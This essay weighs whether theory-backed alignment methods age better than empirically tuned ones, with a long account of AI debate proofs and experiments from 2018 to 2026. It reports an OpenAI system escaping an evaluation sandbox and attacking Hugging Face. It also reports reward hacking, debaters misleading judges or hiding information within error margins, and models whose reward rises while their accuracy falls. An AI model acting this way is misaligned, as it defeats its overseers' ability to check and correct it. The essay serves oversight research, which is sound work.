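# Do theoretically grounded alignment methods age better than empirically tuned ones?

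## What it means for an alignment method to age, and why theory might help

An AI alignment method is a technique for making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or for checking whether it already does. Some methods come with an explanation, a derivation or, in a few cases, a mathematical proof of why they work. Researchers found others by trying many variants and keeping the one that scored best. A method that suited the models of 2022 may do little for those of 2026, and researchers disagree about which kind of method holds up better as models change. Even if theory does help a method last longer, the method may take so long to test that this advantage is gone before anyone can rely on it.

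### How developers build a language model

Most current alignment methods apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build these models in stages. First, in pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the billions of numerical weights in a neural network until the network predicts the next fragment of text well, across a large share of all online writing. The resulting network will continue any document plausibly, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of example answers that people write or select. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

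In 2022 that signal came mostly from people. Raters compared pairs of answers, and developers trained a second network to predict the raters' choices. They then trained the language model to produce answers that the second network scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Pretraining has changed least since then. Models still learn to predict text, and they are still transformers, a neural network design from 2017, though engineers have replaced many of its parts. The later stages are very different. AI models now supply much of the feedback that human raters used to give, often by judging answers against a written list of principles. From late 2024 developers added long runs of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark, such as maths problems with known answers, and models began writing out long stretches of reasoning before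 they answer. Developers then began training models on multi-step work with web browsers and other software.

Some developers also add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and the later stages. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes experiments on how such a stage affects alignment. OpenAI left its safety training out of these experiments because safety training might strengthen the effect of midtraining or interfere with it. The effect of one method could therefore depend on which other stages surround it. Developers have changed the stages after pretraining the most, and most alignment training happens in those stages.

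### Three ways to age

A method ages when it loses its usefulness as models and training change.

It may fail. RLHF needs raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, asks the reader to picture a future model that helps to run a business and proposes a long series of actions along with the computer code to carry them out. Does the plan break any law? If the rater cannot follow the plan, the rater ends up rewarding plans that look lawful. The training runs exactly as before and teaches the wrong thing. (This is a forecast about stronger models. Aschenbrenner grants that RLHF works pretty well on current ones.)

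An alignment method may no longer apply as AI systems change. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that text for signs of bad intent. Tim Hua notes in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, that this kind of work isn't possible when a system has no visible reasoning.

A method can also age because nobody needs it any more. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough. If he is right, many unfinished methods became obsolete before anyone used them, though Transformer disagrees with him, as its headline suggests.

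A developer notices at once when a monitor has no text to read, but may not notice for a long time when a method still runs and gives wrong results. Failure is therefore the most harmful of these outcomes.

Transfer means that a method works on a model or training setup other than the one its inventors developed it on. Validation is evidence that a method works at the scale and in the conditions where developers mean to use it. A method can transfer between small models and still lack validation, because developers train on tasks that take hours and may then give the model work that takes weeks.

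### Four degrees of grounding

A theoretically grounded method comes with a stated explanation of why it works, while an empirically tuned method was adopted because it scored well in experiments, without such an explanation. Some cases fall between an experimental score alone and a proof, and it helps to arrange them on a scale.

| What stands behind the method | Example | What a developer can check when the model changes |
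|---|---|---|
| No account | A penalty in training whose strength someone picked because it gave the best scores | The score, by running everything again |
| An explanation of the mechanism | Splitting a network's activity into a few active components at a time, on the ground that any one task uses little of what the network has learned | Whether the mechanism is still present |
| An objective derived from stated premises | Direct preference optimisation, a training formula that follows from assumptions about how people choose between answers | Whether the premises still fit the data and the training |
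| A proof under listed assumptions | Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, with theorems about which questions the judge can settle | Each assumption separately |

The proofs in the bottom row each establish a guarantee, meaning that some property holds whenever the listed assumptions hold. The theorem remains true, but its assumptions can stop describing the models that people build, and nothing in the proof will show that this has happened.

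The right-hand column gives most of the reason to expect theory to help. Researchers who know why a method works know what would have to change for it to stop working, and can look for that change before trusting the method on a new model. If they have only a score, they have to repeat the experiment, which is expensive on the largest models.

Real methods are rarely purely grounded or purely tuned. *Empirically, current LLM behavior is better predicted by a model* reduces basically all modern techniques for giving a language model a skill or a tendency to one recipe: define a metric for how much you like an output, sample outputs from the model, then adjust the weights to make the outputs you liked more likely. RLHF fits the recipe, and so do the methods that replace human raters with written principles. Each version leaves many choices open, including hyperparameters, which are settings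 such as the learning rate that the developer chooses and the network does not learn. Even when the objective is derived from theory, the learning rate is not. So when a grounded method performs poorly on a new model, the theory may be fine and the settings wrong, and it takes more experiments to find out.

### The case that theory lasts

In January 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that researchers should look for principles likely to survive the next change of paradigm, even without knowing what the new paradigm will be. His main example is a theorem Emmy Noether published in 1918, which ties each symmetry of the laws of physics to a conserved quantity. For example, energy is conserved if the laws stay the same over time, and momentum is conserved if they are the same everywhere in space. Noether's proof covered only classical systems. When quantum mechanics replaced classical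 physics as the fundamental theory within a few decades, the proof did not carry over, but the link between symmetry and conservation survived in a form that Wentworth considers arguably simpler than the original.

Wentworth added that such principles help people find the next paradigm. He thinks nobody would have reached special relativity without the principles of electrodynamics to narrow the search. He also thought this was urgent for AI. Within ten years the field had gone from image classifiers to image generators, then to transformers and language models, and he expected the next paradigm in less than five years. Work that fits only the current one would probably be discarded.

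Nearly five years later the transformer is still in place, although the training around it has shifted about as much as he expected.

Wentworth's example supports a narrower claim than "theory lasts". Noether's proof was the most rigorous part of her work, but it failed to carry over. Her explanation survived, and explanations sit two rows above proofs in the table. Wentworth's other evidence, from five years at startups, points the same way. Code there turned over within about a year, and one of the things that kept its value was knowledge about users, which the companies often got from experiments in the form of A/B tests. So he found that simple, general knowledge lasted, however people had acquired it. To recognise such knowledge in advance, he recommends trusting one's instincts, with simplicity and generality as the main signs. That is thin guidance, and one famous success in physics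 doesn't show how many elegant principles people expected to last and then dropped.

Another argument for theory is that experience with existing models cannot show that a method will work on the next one, which is the one developers are worried about. Developers can learn that a method does not transfer to a new model by seeing it fail there, but its success on earlier models is evidence only about those models. Evidence of danger is easier to get than evidence of safety, because a single failure shows danger, while safety requires many things to go right in a run that has not happened yet.

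A hard test of transfer would be to have researchers work only on an old model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, and then apply the methods they develop to a 2026 system. An obvious benchmark is an incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI system escaped the closed environment of a cyber-security evaluation and, as Hua describes it, launched an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If years of work on GPT-4o produced nothing that would have prevented the attack, that would be strong evidence against transfer. If the work did produce something, developers would have one more example of successful transfer, but they still wouldn't know whether the method would work on the next model.

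*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* concludes from this reasoning that, for at least some aspects of a system's design, people will have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt. It also concedes that a real science of AI would probably make AI systems more powerful long before it solved alignment.

I don't think this settles the argument in favor of theory. A theory's claims about the next model are also untested on that model. Theory's advantage is that it gives us a list of things to check, but the list is only as good as the theory. Some researchers argue that no leap is needed, because consecutive models differ only slightly, so an aligned model can help supervise its successor, which can then help supervise the next. This works as long as the steps stay small and each model in the chain is actually aligned.

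### The case for experiment

*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues from history that most fields of study have failed dismally to make progress without a constant stream of new evidence, and that alignment will probably be no different. General relativity is a well-known exception. Einstein reasoned from two general principles to its field equations in 1915 and predicted gravitational waves in 1916. But detectors first registered such a wave in 2015, so part of the theory's validation took 99 years.

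Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover is empirical, whether measured by hours of work or by credit for the result. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research, but made an exception for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by her husband, and declared the conflict of interest. One objection at the time was that five years of empirical alignment research had mostly produced more capable models. Cotra agreed that good empirical work was scarcer than it could be, partly, she thought, because some researchers did not share her view of the problem. Her claim is about where effort should go, so the few theoretical methods that succeed could still last longer than the rest.

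In March 2023, Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems, wrote about the Alignment Research Center's attempt to solve alignment through mathematics. He argued that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical, often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and he expected alignment to go the same way. At least one critic disputed this history. In the same essay, he expected RLHF, the great success of the empirical approach, to fail predictably on superhuman models. He based that forecast on a modest kind of theoretical reasoning, asking whether humans will still be able to provide the supervision RLHF depends on. The research he recommended also combines theory and experiment, first considering which methods could plausibly scale and then testing them on current models.

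Hua's 2026 post gives the most detailed account of what might carry over. He supposes that the first AI capable of taking over is not a language model. It might be a system that learns continuously by updating a memory, for instance, or one that relies heavily on symbolic programs. He also assumes that it is not wildly superhuman and that developers can train it to do specific things. Then he goes through current research and asks what would still be of use:

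- Tests that look only at behaviour, such as evaluations for dangerous abilities or for scheming, would run without modification.
- Many experiments would be easy to repeat, such as training a model to have a hidden goal and then seeing whether auditors can find it.
- Tools that split a network's activity into a few active components should carry over to a fair degree. Hua has reasons for this: no task needs all of a system's knowledge, a handful of components is easier to follow than thousands, and different systems may learn similar representations of the same world.
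- Steering a model by adjusting its internal signals directly might carry over too, but here he has no principled reason to expect it.
- Research on written reasoning would transfer poorly.

The items at the top of this list need hardly any theory. A behavioural test transfers because it requires only that the system take an input and produce an output someone can inspect. So a method can be general because it rests on a theory, or because it depends on very little about the model.

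A test can still run after its result has stopped meaning the same thing. Hua himself notes that a personality test that reliably picks out language models that flatter might predict nothing about a different kind of AI. His post is also an argument without experiments, and he wrote it partly to find out whether his planned work would keep its value. People can also read the same result very differently, as a disagreement from November 2025 shows. Anthropic had found that steps to reduce reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting errors in the reward signal, also reduced deception and sabotage. Vie McCoy of OpenAI thought this should move everyone towards believing that alignment is solvable. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) calls the news hopeful but stops well short of that conclusion.

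### What a developer has to weigh

Developers often plan over very short periods. OpenAI writes that its model spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, aims to apply 0 to 3 months ahead, and Anthropic expects its own equivalent to change in important ways. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour these documents aim for will nonetheless have a large influence on later and more powerful models. Alignment methods can also stay in use longer than their inventors planned. A developer who adopts a method several years after its publication inherits tests run on models no longer in use, and settings that suited those models. If the method is purely tuned, the developer has to search for new settings and hope that good ones exist. If there is a theory of why the method works, the developer can first check whether that theory still fits, but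 will probably have to search for settings anyway.

Suppose a method takes *V* years to validate and becomes outdated *L* years after its invention. It then offers *L* − *V* years of reliable use. Grounding may well increase *L*, but if it increases *V* by the same amount, the developer gains no extra years of use. To take made-up numbers, a grounded method that lasts eight years and takes six years to validate gives two years of use, while a tuned method that lasts three years and takes six months to validate gives two and a half. Validation is gradual, so *V* is less precise than this suggests. Still, if Wentworth was roughly right that paradigms in AI last less than five years, a method that needs five years of testing is worth starting only if it rests on something that the next paradigm will keep.

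## The proofs behind AI debate, 2018 to 2026

Debate has one of the longest published records of any alignment method with proofs. Researchers proved the first theorem in 2018, for debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020, debates between people showed that an honest debater with limited computing power often cannot expose a false argument, and researchers have repaired the mathematics three times since then.

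### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a system, called Alice and Bob, each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and developers train both to win, much as programs learn Go by playing against themselves. After training, a developer can ask a question and use the answer without holding a debate.

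Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears nothing about Hawaii, or about how pleasant Alaska is in summer. A full comparison would have to follow every possible argument, but the debate follows a single line of argument because each debater attacks the other's weakest point.

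AI debate depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as a claim to test in each setting, and most experiments with human and AI judges came later.

### What perfect play can settle

To make a proof possible, a fast but limited computer program, *H*, takes the place of the human judge. *H* runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The theorem is about which problems such a judge can settle with help.

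If the judge is given a single proposed answer, it can settle the problems in a class called NP. These are problems, such as giant sudokus, whose solutions are quick to check even if they are very hard to find. A human rater who marks one answer at a time is in roughly the same position as this judge.

Nearly all computer scientists believe that PSPACE is a larger class, though nobody has proved it. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. The answer may have no short proof, because it depends on all the possible lines of play.

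Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play on both sides, debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in PSPACE. The proof is short. Judging a single answer to a question *q* means asking whether some *x* exists that satisfies *H*. If Bob may reply, the judge is asking whether Alice has an *x* that survives every reply *y*. With more turns the condition becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

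where ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every". A textbook result establishes that one can write every PSPACE problem in this form. Each ∃ is a move by Alice and each ∀ is a move by Bob, so the formula already describes a debate, and Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

Counting prime numbers shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are 50,847,535 primes below a billion, which is one too many. She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get her count for the upper half. Since her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob names that half. They repeat this with the half Bob names, and after about 30 rounds a single number is left. The judge checks whether it is prime. In all, the judge does some subtraction and one primality test, instead of testing a billion numbers.

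This theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge has limited computing power but never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues acknowledged these conditions and called the complexity results "analogies only". They also raised concerns that the theorem doesn't cover. They knew of no theory explaining why self-play training should settle on perfect play. They also worried that two debaters might both learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

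### The honest debater who cannot find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happened when people played the game against each other. They fixed several problems, such as debaters dodging questions or changing the meaning of a word halfway through. They could not fix one problem, which they named the obfuscated arguments problem.

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong but neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument and a vague objection, and almost any step the judge checks will be correct.

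Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors by picking some number *X* and making two claims, that there is no factor below *X* and that there is no factor above *X*. One of these must be false. If the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could repeat the trick with different values of *X* and factor the number. (Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge, because it looks so unlike an honest one.)

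The more worrying cases came from physics puzzles about icebergs, trains and a ball on a string. The researchers could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. To build one, a debater repeatedly assumes sub-claims that are each probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has many false premises from which they can prove whatever they like. The debater doesn't know which premises are false, so an opponent cannot expose the argument by being slightly better informed. It is less clear whether other experts could have spotted the flaws, because nobody tested that systematically.

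The assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power failed. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half Alice got wrong, but a Bob with limited computing power may know only that the total is wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater is limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is NP with random checks allowed. For these problems, the entire argument can be written out and checked quickly. This removed most of debate's advantage over judging a single answer.

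The 2018 theorem was still true, though its assumption had been false of every computer even then, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei knew. They had hoped that debaters would have clever internal shortcuts and could explain just enough of them to the judge. Barnes and Christiano's human experts often did have such shortcuts, in the form of intuition and experience, but could not turn them into steps that a layperson could check.

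"AI safety via debate" (2018) describes two kinds of long argument that a judge could still trust. One is short enough to search for a single flaw. The other is so robust that its conclusion fails only if many steps fail, so a random check has a decent chance of finding a bad one. Six years later, researchers proved a theorem about the second kind.

### Writing everything out

The first repair, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), requires Alice to write down every step of her reasoning instead of leaving most of the argument unseen. Bob then names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks it. An honest Bob can go through the steps with about as much effort as Alice spent writing them, so she can't hide a flaw. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater and the judge both work within realistic limits. The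 honest debater wins in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

The number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the reasoning. In the simplest version, which assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question, a handful of judgements is enough for an argument of any length. The proof treats human judgement as a black box that can be questioned but not inspected. This rules out some well-known shortcuts from complexity theory, which need access to the inner workings of whatever they verify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get round this by having two debaters compete.

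Real raters disagree, so another version of the theorem treats each judgement as a probability. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the plan is to collect the published trials and leave out any with clear flaws. Alice reports that 75% of people would call a certain trial flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge the trial, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

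The guarantee now also requires that small shifts in individual judgements not add up to a large shift in the final answer. If every judgement moves by at most one percentage point, the final probability must move by less than *K* points, for some number *K*. The number of human judgements grows with the square of *K* but stays constant as the argument gets longer.

The number of human judgements is constant but large. With *K* = 1, the figures in the published protocol work out at about 20 million judgements of the one disputed step. People writing proofs of this kind rarely try to keep such numbers low, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues report different constants in a second version of the proof, which they checked line by line with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. Developers could surely manage with far fewer judgements, but the theorem would not cover that case unless somebody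 proved it again with the smaller number.

The bigger restriction is that Alice must be able to produce a complete argument that a person with unlimited patience could check. That is close to the limit Barnes and Christiano had described. Doubly-efficient debate removes the obfuscated arguments problem by accepting this limit and making the judge's share of the work very small.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how small that share can be by counting the bits a judge must read. Suppose a circuit of *s* logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob names one gate, and the judge reads Bob's pointer and three of Alice's values, a total of log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a circuit of a billion gates, that is about 33 bits. The paper also proves that every problem an efficient debate can decide requires the judge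 to read only a logarithmic number of bits. However, the debaters in this result are again all-powerful, so it describes the best case for the judge and makes no progress on obfuscation.

### Making Bob give odds

Writing everything out takes a lot of work. For a large software change, Alice would have to document how and why every part works and answer every plausible criticism in advance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that focus on one part of an argument, but changes who has to find the flaw.

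Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns each sub-claim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

This reverses the burden that made the 2018 game fail. Suppose Alice has written code with a bug that neither debater can find. Bob gives low probabilities to her claims that the parts work, and Alice cannot show that any one of these probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth, and that he needs not much more computation than she uses.

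Under this protocol, an honest Alice can lose while defending a true claim. If her argument has 100 independent steps and Bob gives each a 99% probability, the whole argument has a probability of only about 37%, and she may be unable to show that 99% is too low for any single step. The theorem therefore requires that she can find a stable way to split the claim into sub-claims, so that small changes to their probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. The protocol rejects true claims for which Alice cannot efficiently find such a split. It still rejects false claims when stability fails, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

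The protection against lies is weaker than before in two ways. It holds only on average over a range of questions, so a dishonest Alice could still win on a few. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, because the proof fixes her strategy first and then constructs one for Bob that beats it (a Stackelberg equilibrium).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state in their July 2026 version that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. The original definition used the conditional probability that one sub-claim is true given that others are, while the corrected one uses the separate probability of each sub-claim. Most discussions of whether a guarantee will last focus on whether its assumptions still hold, but checking every assumption would not have revealed this error in the proof.

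### The majority vote

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who found and fixed that error, then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate.

Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of the papers in some field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. Bob has no idea which papers are sound. But if the main claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones that Alice has misreported as supporting. These are hidden among the two thirds she named. If Bob picks one of those at random, his chance of hitting a false one is at least

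(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

Sixteen independent checks would catch her about 99% of the time, whether the field has a hundred papers or a hundred thousand.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. If she is wrong about just one of the 50, there is no majority, and Bob has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the error by checking one at random. To be certain, he has to check all 50. Li and colleagues let Bob object that the argument is too sensitive, and if he is right, Alice loses immediately. So she has to find a less sensitive argument or give up the claim.

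The measure of sensitivity is a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. It is the smallest total weight that can be spread over the sub-claims so that every group whose reversal would flip the main conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. Suppose the conclusion holds when a majority of 99 sub-claims are true. If 50 are true, reversing any one of them flips the conclusion, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If 66 are true, it takes 17 reversals to lose the majority, so each needs a weight of only 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9.

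Bob computes these weights and picks a sub-claim at random, with heavier ones more likely. If Alice's main claim is false, correcting all her false sub-claims would flip the conclusion, so their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ. Bob therefore picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. The debate moves to that sub-claim, Alice splits it again, and this repeats for *d* levels until a human can judge the last piece directly. If the main claim is false, the last piece is also false with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so Bob needs on the order of ρᵈ runs to catch the error reliably.

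For example, with three levels and 99 sub-claims at each split, the full tree ends in 970,299 small questions. With ρ = 4, a single run catches a lie at least one time in 64, and about 300 runs raise the chance of catching it to 99%. With ρ = 50, a single run catches a lie at least one time in 125,000.

This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for each individual question, and honest play is best for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect that to make training much more stable, but they report no experiment testing it.

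They also prove that no checker can do much better. If every split in the tree has sensitivity of at least ρ and the small questions at the bottom are all different, any checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 0.98 × ρᵈ human judgements, even if Bob is honest and the checker can see the whole tree. In the example with ρ = 4, that is 63. The bound assumes that human judgement is a black box, so getting past it would require knowing something about how people judge, beyond the answers they give.

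Arguments in which every step must hold remain out of reach. If a conclusion needs all *n* sub-claims to be true, ρ equals *n*, and random checking saves nothing. Ordinary mathematical proofs have this structure, and legal contracts arguably do too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies millions, to motivate doubly-efficient debate in 2023. That method can handle such a contract if Alice can write out the full case for every clause.

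### Two objections from 2026

All of these theorems are about whether the judge reaches the right verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a debater usually has many ways to win honestly, and can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. They analyze the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports probabilities. The judge has to tolerate small errors in these reports, about 1/600 when *K* = 1, and Alice can pass on hidden information by adjusting each number within that margin. Each number carries almost no information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and Alice's chance of winning barely changes.

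A partial remedy is to have Bob also check for a consistent bias across a run of consecutive reports. This narrows the margin but gives the judge more work, and it addresses only this one strategy. The demonstration is a mathematical model without language models, and leaking one hidden fact to a judge who may not notice is not obviously harmful. The more worrying case is a debater that chooses among true statements to steer the judge's later decisions. The theorems were not meant to rule this out, so a developer who relies on them needs some other protection against it.

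The other objection is that training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work analysed a game between debaters who already know how the judge will rule, whereas in training they have to work out the judge's standards from the verdicts. The paper constructs cases in which two opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

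Judge errors can also do more damage in debate than in ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the true answer after each guess. There, 100 wrong labels cause roughly 100 mistakes plus a smaller term. Lechner and colleagues show that in some debate problems, the best learner makes 10 mistakes under a perfect judge but on the order of 1,000 if the judge errs in 100 rounds. These are constructed worst cases, and nobody knows how common they are in practice. Still, "AI Safety via Debate" had already raised doubts in 2018 about whether self-play would converge, and the three repairs mostly did not address that question.

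Lechner and colleagues also doubt an assumption behind the whole programme's theorems, that the debaters' advantage over the judge is greater computing power. They think a powerful AI's advantage is more likely to be that it has learned facts about the world that people haven't. Barnes and Christiano had conceded a similar point in 2020, when they wrote that debate is suited to checking step-by-step reasoning and much less suited to checking knowledge that comes from patterns in data. If most of the knowledge in future models comes from such patterns, better protocols will help less than the theorems suggest.

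### Which assumptions can age

None of these proofs mentions an architecture. Irving and colleagues stressed in 2018 that debate "does not restrict the structure of the agents". Machines were then far from holding a real conversation, so the first experiment used debaters that revealed pixels of handwritten digits. The theorem did not have to change when fluent language models arrived. This is real transfer, but it was easy to achieve because the proofs treat a debater as anything that sends messages and has a given amount of computing power.

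Neither of the failures so far counts as ageing in the strict sense, because no change in models or training caused it. The 2018 proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which was unrealistic from the start, and people exposed the problem by playing the game. The error in the prover-estimator theorem was mathematical. Going through the assumptions one at a time helps show which could age.

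| Assumption | Proofs that need it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters have unlimited computing power | The 2018 theorem; the 2026 result on how much the judge reads | For every real model |
| A complete argument exists that a patient person could check | Doubly-efficient debate | When a model reaches good answers by routes it cannot spell out |
| Alice can split the claim so that a few errors don't overturn it | Prover-estimator and sensitivity-based debate | On tasks where every step has to be right |
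| The judge settles the last small question correctly | All, with an allowance for disagreement among raters in one version of doubly-efficient debate | When raters lack the knowledge, or a debater learns to mislead them |
| Training finds the winning strategy | All, if developers use debate for training | Unknown |

A new architecture would not by itself break any of the first four, but more capable models could, because they are more likely to reach correct answers that no human-readable argument supports and to find out what misleads a rater. Longer tasks also require more resources. With ρ = 4, a task that needs six levels of splitting instead of three raises the figure of 64 to 4,096. A developer can check for each of these problems before using debate on a new model, which is the advantage a theory should bring, but there is no comparable check for the last row.

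Some parts of this work have also lasted longer than others. The 2018 theorem stopped being a reason for confidence after two years. The informal observation from 2020, that a judge can trust a long argument if it would take many errors to make it fail, has held up for six years, and Li and colleagues have now proved it. Their lower bound may last longer still, because it applies to any future debater, however capable, as long as the only way to learn what people think of a question is to ask them.

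## Training models by debate: what the experiments found

Proofs about debate don't settle whether training will find the honest strategy, so someone has to train a model by debate and check whether its answers improve. Few teams tried this on language models before 2026. Most teams studying debate ran an easier test of whether a judge picks the right answer more often after reading a debate.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

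The experiments usually used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by the researcher Julian Michael, describes the set-up. Two debaters who have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge has not read the story, but the debaters can show certified quotations from it. A judge who guesses is right half the time. For comparison, researchers use consultancy, a stand-in for RLHF in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong.

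Early results were mixed, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people debate for one or two turns and found no significant gain in the judges' accuracy. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people did the debating, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024 Khan and colleagues got gains with language models as debaters, still with the story under debate hidden from the judge. A 2024 DeepMind study, also led by Kenton, let judges see everything the debaters saw on mathematics, code and logic problems, and found smaller and less consistent gains.

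Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) infer in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the benefit in the hidden-story experiments came from debaters retrieving evidence. The proofs are instead about debaters helping a judge check reasoning. But if Lechner and colleagues are right that a powerful AI's main advantage will be knowledge that people lack, the hidden-story experiments are the more realistic test.

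Anthropic reported in 2023 that training models by debate had not yet raised judges' accuracy significantly. The first success came in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on QuALITY questions and had them defend the wrong answer half of the time. They measured success by the judge's accuracy, but a developer cares more about whether the trained model gives better answers outside a debate.

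### The DeepMind study

In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of that question. They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which trains a model using a second AI model's judgments of its answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge, keeping the judge's weights fixed. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it. This imitates a future in which people or older models supervise more capable models.

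The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students, and had known answers, so the researchers could see when the judge was wrong. They compared three ways of training. In the baseline, a model playing Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate arm, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a critique of the solution, and the judge read both. The judge voted eight times, and each player's reward was their share of the votes, so if Alice won six, she got 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. In the last arm, a program compared Alice's answer with the known one, which showed roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

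| Training reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Program checks the answer | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate raised accuracy from the baseline's 72.63% to 74.74%, a small gain that recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the verified reward, which reached 77.30%. That last figure comes from a single run, and at the low end of the run's uncertainty range, 75.85%, debate would have recovered about 65% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

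The results after accuracy peaked matter more, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With debate, her accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps.

The researchers measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Accuracy would be misleading, since a judge that approved every answer would be right 73% of the time about a model that solves 73% of the problems. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer under debate.

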